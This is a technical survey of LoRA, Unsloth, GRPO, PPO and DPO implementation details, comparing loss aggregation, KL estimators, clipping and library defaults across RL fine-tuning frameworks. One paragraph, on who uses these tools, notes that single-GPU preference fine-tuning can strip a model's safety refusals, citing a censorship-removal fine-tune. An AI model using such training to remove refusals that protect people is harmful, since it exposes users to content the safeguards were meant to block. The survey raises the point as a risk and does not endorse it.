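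The memory reduction for the loss is easier to credit to Unsloth. For every token, the model produces a score for each of the 128,256 entries in its vocabulary, and a simple implementation stores two complete tables of these scores. The loss depends only on the probability of the token the policy chose, so Unsloth computes the scores for one part of the batch at a time, keeps the few numbers required and discards the rest. A later version, described in Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning GRPO with 7x Longer Context*, also divides each rollout along its length. For four rollouts of 8,192 tokens, this reduces the peak memory for the scores to a sixteenth of the original.

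The inference engine and the trainer can share one copy of the frozen weights because both use the same ones. Another feature, Standby, relies on generation and training taking turns. Training doesn't need the KV cache, so Unsloth deletes it and uses the space for activations and gradients. In Unsloth's example of an 80 GB card, the weights leave 64 GB free, and each phase can use all of it.

Unsloth's Standby feature helps most when the model's weights nearly fill the GPU's memory. On one H100, it raised the maximum context for Qwen3-32B with 16-bit LoRA from 3,600 to 6,144 tokens, but for Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA only from 42,000 to 47,500. These tests used two rollouts per prompt, the minimum for GRPO, so the more common group of eight would leave less room for context. On a T4, an older 16 GB card, Qwen3-4B completed 40 training steps in 40 minutes with Standby and 28 steps in 39 minutes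 without it. Even at the faster rate, 1,000 steps would take about 17 hours.

Unsloth also has its own GPU code for LoRA. *REx86* (2025), a paper on an assistant for analysing machine code, describes how Unsloth's code reorders matrix multiplications. For the matrix above, multiplying the input by $A$ and then by $B$ takes 131,072 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million if the GPU first builds $BA$.

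Unsloth says in its *Reinforcement Learning RL Guide* that 5 GB of GPU memory is enough for reinforcement learning on models of up to 1.5B parameters, and 15 GB for models of up to 17B. The weights of a 17B model take 8.5 GB at 4 bits, so training one in 15 GB is possible, but only with short rollouts or small groups.

Outside measurements are fewer and mostly more modest. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a language model for statistics, reports that in preliminary tests Unsloth used 20% to 30% less memory than Hugging Face's standard trainer and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast. *Domain Specific Specialization in Low-Resource Settings* (2026) reports a drop from 40 GB to 16 GB and a 2.1-fold speedup. But the standard libraries had run out of memory on the 40 GB GPU, so their true requirement is unknown. *Chronicals* (2026), which promotes a rival framework, reports that one very fast Unsloth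 run had a gradient of zero and wasn't training. A rival has an interest in such a finding, but it is sensible to check for a zero gradient with any library. All three comparisons used ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't test weight sharing or Standby.

### Does LoRA learn as much as full training?

The strongest evidence for LoRA comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, and colleagues at Thinking Machines. The company sells LoRA training through Tinker, so it benefits from a good result, but the experiments were unusually careful. They covered ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every setting, including full fine-tuning.

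Trained with reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak accuracy with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. Qwen3-8B gave the same result on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

Thinking Machines had expected this because reinforcement learning gives the policy so little information. Supervised training provides information at every token, but in a method like GRPO a whole rollout provides roughly one bit, which is whether it was right. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

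*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) describes a method that combines fixed random matrices with a few trained parameters shared by all layers. Training 13 parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

Much of the 15-point gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raises that to 91.8%. The lower starting score behind the 15-point gain probably reflects a different prompt or way of extracting answers. The harder tests are better evidence. Across six benchmarks, the average was 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 parameters trained, 54.6% with about 100,000, and 55.2% with full training. For a mathematics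 model that had no general instruction training, the gap between training 100,000 parameters and full training was larger, at 55.0% against 59.5%.

Two other groups found that LoRA could fail, and neither tuned the learning rate separately for each rank:

| Experiment | Policy | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B | Tuned for each setting | Rank 1 and above match full training |
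| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tuned for each adapter size | 54.6% with 100,000 parameters, 55.2% in full |
| Yin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Shared by all methods | 40.5% at rank 1, 42.5% at rank 32, 44.9% in full |
| Kazakov and Javat | Qwen3-8B | Shared by all ranks | 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64, 4.7% at rank 128, 77.3% in full |

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, used TRL and a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. They conclude that people should stop using plain LoRA for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They report an average score of 40.5% for both rank-1 LoRA and the untrained model, which means that training at rank 1 didn't improve the average. But their reported averages don't equal the mean of their six benchmark scores. That mean is 36.6% for both rank-32 LoRA and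 the untrained model, so LoRA seems not to have improved the average at rank 32 either.

A learning rate that was too low could explain this. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times the best rate for full training, and perhaps 15 times in runs shorter than about 100 steps. Yin and colleagues tried lower rates for LoRA but no higher ones.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which low ranks worked well and high ranks collapsed. When they repeated the main settings with a second random seed, the boundary between the two was nearly the same. Larger batches worsened the results. At rank 64, doubling the batch size from 64 to 128 cut the score from 73.1% to 8.7%. Rank alone can't be the cause, because Thinking Machines had trained the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. Kazakov and Javat say that tuning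 each rank separately could move the boundary.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, offer a likely explanation. With the $\alpha/r$ scaling in the formula above and a random $A$, they found that roughly the same learning rate is best at every rank, but a slightly higher one makes training diverge. Kazakov and Javat used this scaling, so the learning rate in their high-rank runs may have been slightly too high. If the code leaves out the division by $r$, the best rate falls as the rank rises. If it also starts with a random $B$ and sets $A$ to zero, the best rate is about the same as for full training. A user who copies a learning rate from another library therefore needs to copy its scaling and initialisation too.

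Both groups recommend DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the length and direction of each column of weights separately. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, it scored 46.6% at 1.5B, above full training, but at 7B it beat LoRA by only 55.0% to 54.8%. In Kazakov and Javat's main test, DoRA averaged 74.4% over three seeds and full training 73.2%, with standard deviations of about 11 and 8 points. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared nine LoRA variants with plain LoRA on fine-tuning tasks, and all came within 1% to 2% of one another once the learning rates were tuned. Tuning the learning rate seems a better use of time than switching between LoRA variants.

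LoRA has limits that tuning may not remove. Thinking Machines found that in supervised training, it falls behind full training when the dataset holds more information than the adapter can store, and that in some settings it performs worse with large batches at any rank. Adapting only the attention matrices, as many older recipes do, also worked less well than adapting the feed-forward matrices with the same number of parameters. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that LoRA often trails full training when a model learns a series of different tasks, and that high-rank adapters leave much of their rank unused.

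Tuning can still account for much of LoRA's apparent disadvantage. In a supervised test reported in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026), full training beat LoRA by 2.06 percentage points at classifying unsafe prompts, averaged over 15 seeds. But at the learning rate used for that comparison, LoRA's validation score was 3.4 points lower than at its best rate, while full training's was only 0.2 points lower. The best rates were 0.00005 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full training, again a tenfold difference.

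LoRA also saves some computation. Full training needs three large matrix multiplications per layer, one forward and two backward, and LoRA replaces one of these with much smaller ones. This cuts the trainer's arithmetic by nearly a third. In online reinforcement learning, where generation takes most of each step's time, that shortens the step by only about 6% to 12%.

### Sending only the adapter

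When generation runs on separate GPUs, LoRA also reduces the data sent to synchronise weights. The inference engine already has the frozen weights, so the trainer can send only the adapter. Hugging Face puts a rank-32 adapter at about 50 MB and the transfer at under a millisecond, compared with the usual 100 to 500 milliseconds for the full weights. The 50 MB figure is consistent with adapters on only the attention matrices. With adapters on every matrix, as Thinking Machines recommends, an 8B model has about 87 million adapter parameters at rank 32. These take up 175 MB in 16 bits, which is still about 90 times smaller than the model.

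Not every library takes advantage of this. Hugging Face's March 2026 survey found the following:

| LoRA in reinforcement learning | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Yes, and they can send only the adapter | AReaL, ART, Atropos, miles, OAT, PRIME-RL, SkyRL, Tunix, verl, verifiers-rl |
| Yes, but no sign of adapter-only transfer | NeMo-RL, PipelineRL, ROLL |
| No | open-instruct, slime, TorchForge |

LoRA support often depends on the training backend. For example, NeMo-RL could not use LoRA for reinforcement learning with Megatron, and ROLL officially supported it only with DeepSpeed. Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to support because each expert needs its own adapter. TRL and OpenRLHF, which the survey doesn't cover, support both LoRA and QLoRA.

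### Who uses these tools

Speakers of less-served languages are among the clearest beneficiaries. *TUDUM* (2026) taught Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish, using rank-64 LoRA with Unsloth and TRL for the supervised stage and then a variant of GRPO. LoRA reduced the hardware required, but the project still needed four H200s. *Domain Specific Specialization in Low-Resource Settings*, which compared candidate models partly on their support for Turkish, used a single GPU rented through Google Colab, a service for running code from a web browser.

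A student can now afford a single training run. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites Tina, a project that improved the reasoning of a 1.5B model with LoRA and reinforcement learning for about $9. Comparing methods properly costs far more, because each must be run with several learning rates and seeds. Kazakov and Javat, of Bahçeşehir University in Istanbul, used a European supercomputer and an NVIDIA grant for their experiments.

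Small companies can also save money when deploying a model, since one inference server can hold many adapters for the same base model and serve a different version to each customer. The *REx86* team, which was building an assistant that runs locally, chose Unsloth because it let them fine-tune larger models with less hardware. Independent safety researchers presumably benefit too, since they can train several adapters with different rewards to see how each reward changes a model's behaviour, then publish the small files for others to check.

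Fine-tuning on a single GPU can also weaken a model's safety training. Preference training raises the probability of whatever the user rewards, including answers that the original developer trained the model to refuse to give. Freezing the base weights doesn't prevent this, because the adapter still changes the output. In the same February 2025 post on Unsloth's memory savings, Daniel and Michael Han pointed users to R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had fine-tuned to remove censorship while keeping its reasoning ability. Perplexity wanted the model to answer questions about politically censored topics, and R1 is far too large to train on one GPU. But a user with an 8B model and one GPU can apply the same kind of training to refusals that protect people.

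## Why do two implementations of PPO or GRPO give different results?

Anyone who implements PPO or GRPO has to make many decisions that the formulas don't specify, such as what the policy does after it has ended its answer, how to average the loss over tokens, and how to compute the gradient of the KL penalty. Two libraries' versions of GRPO can therefore train different models from the same data. The problem isn't specific to language models. Pan cites earlier research in which code-level choices explained much of the reported gap between PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm.

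### Matching OpenAI's 2019 curves

Hugging Face had a good deal of trouble reproducing OpenAI's results in 2023, when its researchers rewrote lm-human-preferences, the code OpenAI had released with the Ziegler paper. Some of the original data was lost or corrupted, and the old code would run only on a machine with eight 32 GB V100 GPUs. The researchers wanted to match the original learning curves on two tasks, continuing a text in a positive tone and continuing it in a descriptive style. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports a very close match.

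Implementations can differ in how they end a response. OpenAI's 2019 code always samples 24 tokens, even if the policy produces the end-of-text token earlier. Hugging Face's generation code can stop at that token, so a simple reimplementation using it would pass different text to the reward model. After sampling, the 2019 code cuts the response at the first full stop from token 16 onwards, and gives any response without one a fixed score of −1. OpenAI's next codebase, for summarisation, stops at the end-of-text token.

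Another source of difference is reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each minibatch to a standard deviation of 1. OpenAI's version leaves the mean unchanged. By default, PyTorch divides by one less than the number of values, so it computes a slightly larger variance than TensorFlow. In Hugging Face's example of nine rewards, the lowest reward, 1.2, becomes 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch. The difference shrinks as the batch grows.

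The optimiser had the clearest measured effect. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, epsilon. TensorFlow and PyTorch add epsilon at different points in the calculation, so with Adam's usual settings, epsilon is effectively about 32 times as large in TensorFlow on the first step. If a weight's gradient equals epsilon, PyTorch's first step moves the weight by half the learning rate, while TensorFlow's moves it by about 3% of the learning rate.

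Hugging Face recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from an OpenAI run and trained on them with PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam. After two epochs, the largest increase in any token's probability was a factor of 1.81 with PyTorch's version and 1.23 with TensorFlow's. PPO clipped 4.4 times as many tokens with PyTorch's version. Using TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch reduced the largest increase to a factor of 1.25. The small GPT-2 model's final performance was about the same with either version. With the larger GPT-2 XL, the KL divergence in one PyTorch run reached 17.5, although the target was 6.

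Apart from the optimiser, there is little evidence about which details mattered. In an informal test, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance fell when the code did not divide the logits by the sampling temperature. Hugging Face did not isolate the effects of whitening or of sampling past the end-of-text token. It also gave up on the 2019 summarisation tasks, where training was brittle and one run took almost four days at $31 an hour. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, 2024) lists more than 20 details for reproducing OpenAI's later summarisation work.

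### Averaging the loss over tokens

GRPO added new choices of this kind, the most debated of which is loss aggregation. Suppose a group has two rollouts, a correct one of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 900. Their advantages are +1 and −1. The trainer has to combine 1,000 token losses into one number, and three common rules give the tokens very different weights:

| Rule | TRL's name | Weight of each token in the correct rollout | Weight of each token in the wrong rollout | Wrong rollout's share of the total |
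|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each response, then across responses | grpo | 0.005 | 0.00056 | 50% |
| Average over all tokens | dapo | 0.001 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Divide by a fixed 1,000 tokens per response | dr_grpo | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 90% |

Under the first rule, a token in the short rollout counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The other two rules give every token in the batch the same weight, so long rollouts dominate the update. Those two rules differ when rollout lengths change during training. If both rollouts doubled in length, the average over all tokens would halve each token's weight, but the fixed divisor would keep it at 0.0005.

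Even "all tokens" is ambiguous, since large batches are usually split over several GPUs and several smaller passes. Swift's *Loss Types*, from the documentation of Alibaba's ms-swift, describes a count over every GPU. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists TRL settings for published methods, warns that TRL does not extend the count over the passes whose gradients it accumulates. (Averaging mistakes at this point have caused real bugs.)

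### Where the length bias comes from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that the first rule is wrong, and derived the correct one from the quantity that training is supposed to maximise. The expected reward is the sum over all possible responses of their probability times their reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

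$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid s_t)\,(R-b)\Big]$$

where $o$ is a response of $|o|$ tokens, $o_t$ its token at position $t$, $s_t$ the text before it, $R$ the reward and $b$ a baseline. Subtracting a baseline changes nothing on average, provided it does not depend on the sampled token, because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1 and the gradient of 1 is zero. The group's average reward does contain the rollout's own reward, but this only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight.

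The formula does not divide by the length of the response, so GRPO's division by $|o|$ changes what the policy learns. If two wrong rollouts have the same advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other has 900, GRPO lowers the probability of each token in the short one nine times as strongly. Wrong answers become longer as a result. Among correct answers, GRPO favors short ones because it raises the probability of each of their tokens more strongly.

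This matters because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many people took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss caused part of this growth. In March 2025, they also classed the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl as length-biased, along with two open replications of R1-Zero, even though the PPO formula doesn't divide by response length. They suspect that developers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

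The corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), replaces the response length with a constant such as the maximum length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which the formula doesn't contain either.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

No longer dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt contributes. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half are correct. Dividing by it therefore enlarges the advantages most for prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

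| Correct rollouts out of eight | Average size of the advantage, undivided | Average size, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A prompt with half its rollouts correct still has the largest effect, but the division cuts its lead over a prompt with one correct rollout from 2.3 times to 1.5 times. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the group's standard deviation as the quantity behind all three methods. It also cites an earlier proof that, with large groups and no clipping, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate, while the version without the division maximises $p$. The slope of GRPO's objective is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. A user who cares mainly about hard problems might well prefer this objective to average accuracy, so "bias" is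 a slightly unfair word here.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) uses "biased" in another sense. It considers only groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts, since the others provide no learning signal, and proves that the advantages in those mixed groups are systematically off. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation or by response length also changes the size of the loss. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), leaving out the standard deviation can shrink the advantages almost threefold in a group of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Leaving out the response length, with nothing in its place, multiplies the loss by 1,000 to 30,000. Adam cancels most of a constant factor like this because it divides each gradient by the gradient's recent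 size. But the KL penalty in GRPO's loss doesn't shrink with the advantages, so the same KL coefficient restrains training more strongly without the division by the standard deviation.

### Does Dr. GRPO train better models?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Accuracy was similar. They saw the same pattern in response length with a 3B Llama model. Their main comparison removes both divisions at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

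*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed one thing at a time while training a 1B model on school mathematics. After 80 steps, standard GRPO solved 52.6% of the problems. Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% with one random seed and 54.4% with another, and was the only one of four variants to beat the standard run on both seeds. This is weak evidence because the gains are about the size of the difference between seeds, and 80 steps may be too few for a length bias to build up. The prompt mattered far more. Training more than doubled accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but hardly changed it when the prompt contained only the question.

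Lite PPO, a recipe from 2025, has more in common with Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO than their descriptions suggest. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, while Lite PPO keeps it but uses the standard deviation of the whole batch. This divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so it removes the difficulty weighting just as Dr. GRPO does. Lite PPO's only other choice is to average the loss over all tokens. According to Hugging Face's summary, these two choices together consistently improve on GRPO and DAPO, another GRPO variant.

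The case against averaging the loss within each response seems fairly strong, at least for anyone who cares about response length. It is less clear whether dividing by the group's standard deviation does any harm.

### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT's PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, where it only changes how a rollout is scored. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss, so the trainer differentiates it directly.

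The exact divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so frameworks estimate it from the tokens that the policy sampled. With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, there are three usual estimators, and GRPO's loss uses $k_3$:

$$k_1=-\log q,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log q)^2,\qquad k_3=q-1-\log q$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.1, then $k_1$ is 0.69, $k_2$ is 0.24 and $k_3$ is 0.19. If the two probabilities are swapped, $k_1$ becomes −0.69, $k_2$ stays at 0.24 and $k_3$ rises to 0.31. Averaged over many tokens, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both give the true divergence, while $k_2$ is slightly off. $k_3$ is also usually less noisy than $k_1$ and never negative, which explains much of its popularity.

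An appendix to *SeRL* (2025) states that RLOO and REINFORCE++, neither of which uses a critic, put the $k_1$ estimator in the reward. It also prints the estimators with the ratio inverted, which is probably a misprint. Anyone who copied the formulas into code would get a different penalty.

### Right value, wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that an estimator can have the right average value and still train the policy in the wrong direction. The average divergence depends on the policy's weights in two ways, through the value of the estimator for each token and through the choice of which tokens the policy samples. Its gradient has a term for each:

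$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$$

When a framework puts the estimator in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term because it treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Putting the estimator in the reward gives only the second term.

For $k_1$, the first term is zero on average, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average policy gradient. So $k_1$ gives the correct gradient in the reward, but in the loss it only adds noise and does not keep the policy close to the reference model. $k_3$ needs both terms, because using it only in the loss gives the gradient of the divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence, but it gives the correct gradient in the loss.

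A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see the size of the error. Suppose the reference model gives each token probability 0.5. The table shows the average gradient with respect to the policy's probability for the first token, with each estimator in the loss:

| Policy's probability | True gradient | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
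| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | 49.5 |

$k_3$ is as good as the correct estimator while the policy stays close to the reference model, but it can be ten times too strong when the policy moves far away.

Training with $k_3$ in the loss also leads to a different final policy. In an example with only two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the KL coefficient is 0.1. The optimal policy under the intended objective gives the zero-reward response a probability of about 0.005%, compared with 4.8% under the objective with the exchanged divergence.

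Tang and Munos call the use of $k_3$ in the loss a bug, and list TRL and open-instruct among the projects it might affect. They note that all of $k_3$'s restraining effect on the policy comes from the $q-1$ part, which is included only to reduce noise. Scaling that part down would give an equally valid estimate of the divergence but restrain the policy less. Even $k_2$ in the loss is incomplete for whole responses, since it ignores how an early token changes the penalties on later ones.

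*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive the same gradients. The second paper also proposes an estimator with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$. It notes that $k_2$ also becomes biased when the rollouts come from older weights, though generally less than $k_1$ and $k_3$.

### What the KL choice does in practice

When Tang and Munos trained an 8B Llama model on mathematics with a small KL coefficient, putting $k_3$ in the loss worked as well as using the correct gradient. The policy had not moved far enough from the reference model for the difference to matter. They also trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the divergence between them, which starts out large. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ made little progress.

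Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran the broadest comparison, using verl to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

| Estimator and place | Correct gradient? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Yes | Stable, best results |
| $k_1$ in the loss | No | Unstable at several KL coefficients |
| $k_3$ in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
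| $k_3$ in the loss | No | Stable, lower scores |

With a KL coefficient of 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss raised Qwen's scores by 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, in relative terms. Llama's scores rose by 16% and 4%, respectively. Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients should be the default.

The failures of the two unstable set-ups are convincing. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also found, in a different kind of language model, that $k_1$ in the loss let the policy drift without limit, while $k_2$ stayed stable. The gap between the two stable set-ups is harder to interpret. With the same coefficient, $k_3$ in the loss can restrain the policy more, as the example of the two responses shows, and weaker restraint generally gave higher scores in these experiments. So $k_1$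 in the reward may have scored higher partly because it restrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues found that it left the policy concentrated on fewer responses, which fits this explanation, though they say that this doesn't directly account for the scores.

In another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training with no KL penalty did best. The penalty was more useful with old data. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4B model asynchronously with PRIME-RL, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a small penalty prevented this in both of the stable set-ups.

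Frameworks have begun to act on these findings:

| Library | KL penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Off by default. If the user turns it on, TRL multiplies the estimate by the importance ratio | Pan, October 2026 |
| NeMo-RL | Uses Tang and Munos's corrected gradient whenever the penalty is on | Pan, October 2026 |
| OpenRLHF | In the reward unless the user asks for it in the loss | Shah and colleagues |
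| verl | The user can put $k_1$ in the reward with two settings | Shah and colleagues |
| PRIME-RL | Apparently no longer has a KL term in the loss | Shah and colleagues |

TRL's method comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. The importance ratio equals 1 on fresh rollouts, so multiplying the estimate by it leaves the value unchanged, but the ratio's gradient adds the term that automatic differentiation would otherwise miss.

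### When clipping does nothing

The clip range has no effect when there is only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath* and in TRL by default. It matters if the user makes several passes over the same rollouts or divides one large batch among several updates.

Published clip ranges differ widely. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already been updated 15 times before it trained on the last batch. Yet Hugging Face quotes a clip range of 10 for this run, which means clipping would begin only when the importance ratio exceeded 11. The lower limit would be −9, which a ratio can never reach. DAPO uses 0.2 for decreases and 0.28 for increases. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses 0.0003 and 0.0004, but applies these limits to the average ratio over a whole response. For a 1,000-token response, an average ratio of 1.0004 means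 the whole response has become about 1.5 times as likely.

A clip range copied from one recipe to another can therefore be far too loose, far too tight or irrelevant.

### Defaults and copied recipes

TRL's default settings now differ noticeably from the GRPO of *DeepSeekMath*. The first row below gives the defaults from Hugging Face's April 2026 documentation. The next four rows give the recipes on its *Paper Index* page as of August 2026, with an asterisk where a recipe keeps TRL's default. The last row comes from the *grpo config* documentation page of EasyDeL, another training library, as of June 2026.

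| Configuration | Loss averaged over | Advantages divided by standard deviation of | KL coefficient | Clip range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL default | All tokens | Group | 0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Each response | Group* | 0.001 | 10 |
| DAPO | All tokens | Group* | 0 | 0.2 and 0.28 |
| Dr. GRPO | Fixed length | Group* | 0 | 0.2* |
| Lite PPO | All tokens | Whole batch | 0 | 0.2* |
| EasyDeL default | All tokens | Group | 0.04 | 0.2 |

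Since August 2025, TRL has averaged the loss over all tokens by default, and its documentation now recommends against the original GRPO averaging rule. The same script run with default settings before and after that change therefore uses two different algorithms. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same defaults for averaging and scaling as TRL. EasyDeL uses most of the same option names and values as TRL, but its default KL coefficient is 0.04, so a script moved from TRL with default settings would add a KL penalty and a reference model.

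The Dr. GRPO recipe seems to be wrong, because it sets the fixed-length average but leaves on the division by the group's standard deviation. A user who copies it gets only half of the method. The page also has two recipes for DeepSeek-R1. The second, based on an open replication, doesn't set the averaging rule or the clip range, so it uses TRL's defaults for both.

Some differences, such as how the code handles failures, don't appear in any list of settings. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined what 50 popular repositories do when part of a run fails. If a reward function crashes, the Verifiers library records a reward of zero, while TRL's GRPO code marks the reward as missing before it computes advantages. Recording a zero treats the crash as a wrong answer. In a group with seven correct rollouts and one crash, the unscored rollout then gets an advantage of −2.6, and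 training makes all of its tokens less likely even if the answer was right. None of the 50 repositories reported the number of failed rollouts alongside the headline score.

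## How do implementations of DPO differ?

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it needs no rollouts, clipping or group normalisation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints the loss from the original implementation, which is four lines long. For each pair, the loss needs only the four log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the chosen and rejected responses. Libraries differ almost entirely in how they obtain these log-probabilities.

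Some of the libraries share a DPO implementation, and others have none. Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison lists no preference training for verl, PRIME-RL and PipelineRL. LLaMA-Factory, Unsloth and Axolotl get their preference training code from TRL, so a changed default in TRL can change their users' results too. OpenRLHF and torchtune have their own DPO code.

### From messages to tokens

A preference dataset usually stores conversations as lists of messages. A *chat template* turns each list into one text and marks where each turn begins and ends. Many templates also add the special token that starts a text, and so do many tokenizers. If both add it, the policy trains on texts that begin with two start tokens.

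A question on Hugging Face's forum, *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?*, contains code that could easily add a stray start token to a conversation. The code, which the question attributes to Hugging Face's alignment handbook, applies the chat template separately to the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. If the template begins every text with a start token, each response gets one too, and it ends up in the middle of the conversation. TRL now applies the template itself when the dataset contains messages, so users no longer need to write this step. EasyDeL's DPO code adds a start token to the prompt only if the user turns on special tokens. Nobody seems to have measured how a stray start token affects accuracy.

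Implementations also differ in whether they tokenize the prompt and response together or separately. The results can differ because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what comes before them. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* gives an example from Llama's chat format, in which the marker for a user's turn begins with a square bracket. Axolotl tokenized the pieces separately and got token 518 for the bracket, while Hugging Face's template joined the text first and got token 29961. If a model is trained with one and served with the other, every prompt differs slightly from those it was trained on. By 2026 Axolotl took most of its DPO behaviour from TRL, so this mismatch may be gone for DPO.

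Tokenizing the prompt and response separately and then joining the tokens makes it clear exactly where the response starts. Cerebras' *dpo data token generator* tries to keep this advantage while tokenizing the two together. It tokenizes the prompt alone, then the prompt and response together, and treats everything beyond the prompt's length as the response. If the lengths don't add up, it stops with an error, which is much better than training on a boundary that is off by one.

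### Cutting long pairs

TRL truncates the combined prompt and response to 1,024 tokens by default. An early version of its documentation lists "keep_end" as the default truncation mode, while the August 2026 version lists "keep_start", so an old script that relies on the default now trains on different text when an example exceeds the limit.

Both options can damage the training pair. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and a prompt of 1,000, keeping the start leaves room for only 24 tokens of each response. A prompt of 1,024 tokens or more would leave no response tokens, so the pair would provide no training signal. Keeping the end preserves the responses but cuts the start of the prompt. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 700, the prompt is cut to 824 tokens for the chosen response and 324 for the rejected one. The two responses are then conditioned on different prompts,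 so the term $Z(x)$ in the DPO derivation no longer cancels.

In March 2026 one of TRL's maintainers, albertvillanova (2026), in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, proposed dropping the choice altogether. Quentin Gallouédec, another maintainer, then looked at what other libraries did:

| Library | Pairs that are too long |
|---|---|
| torchtune | Keeps the start by default, can keep the end |
| OpenRLHF | Leaves truncation to the tokenizer, then makes the last token an end token |
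| LLaMA-Factory | Mostly keeps the start |
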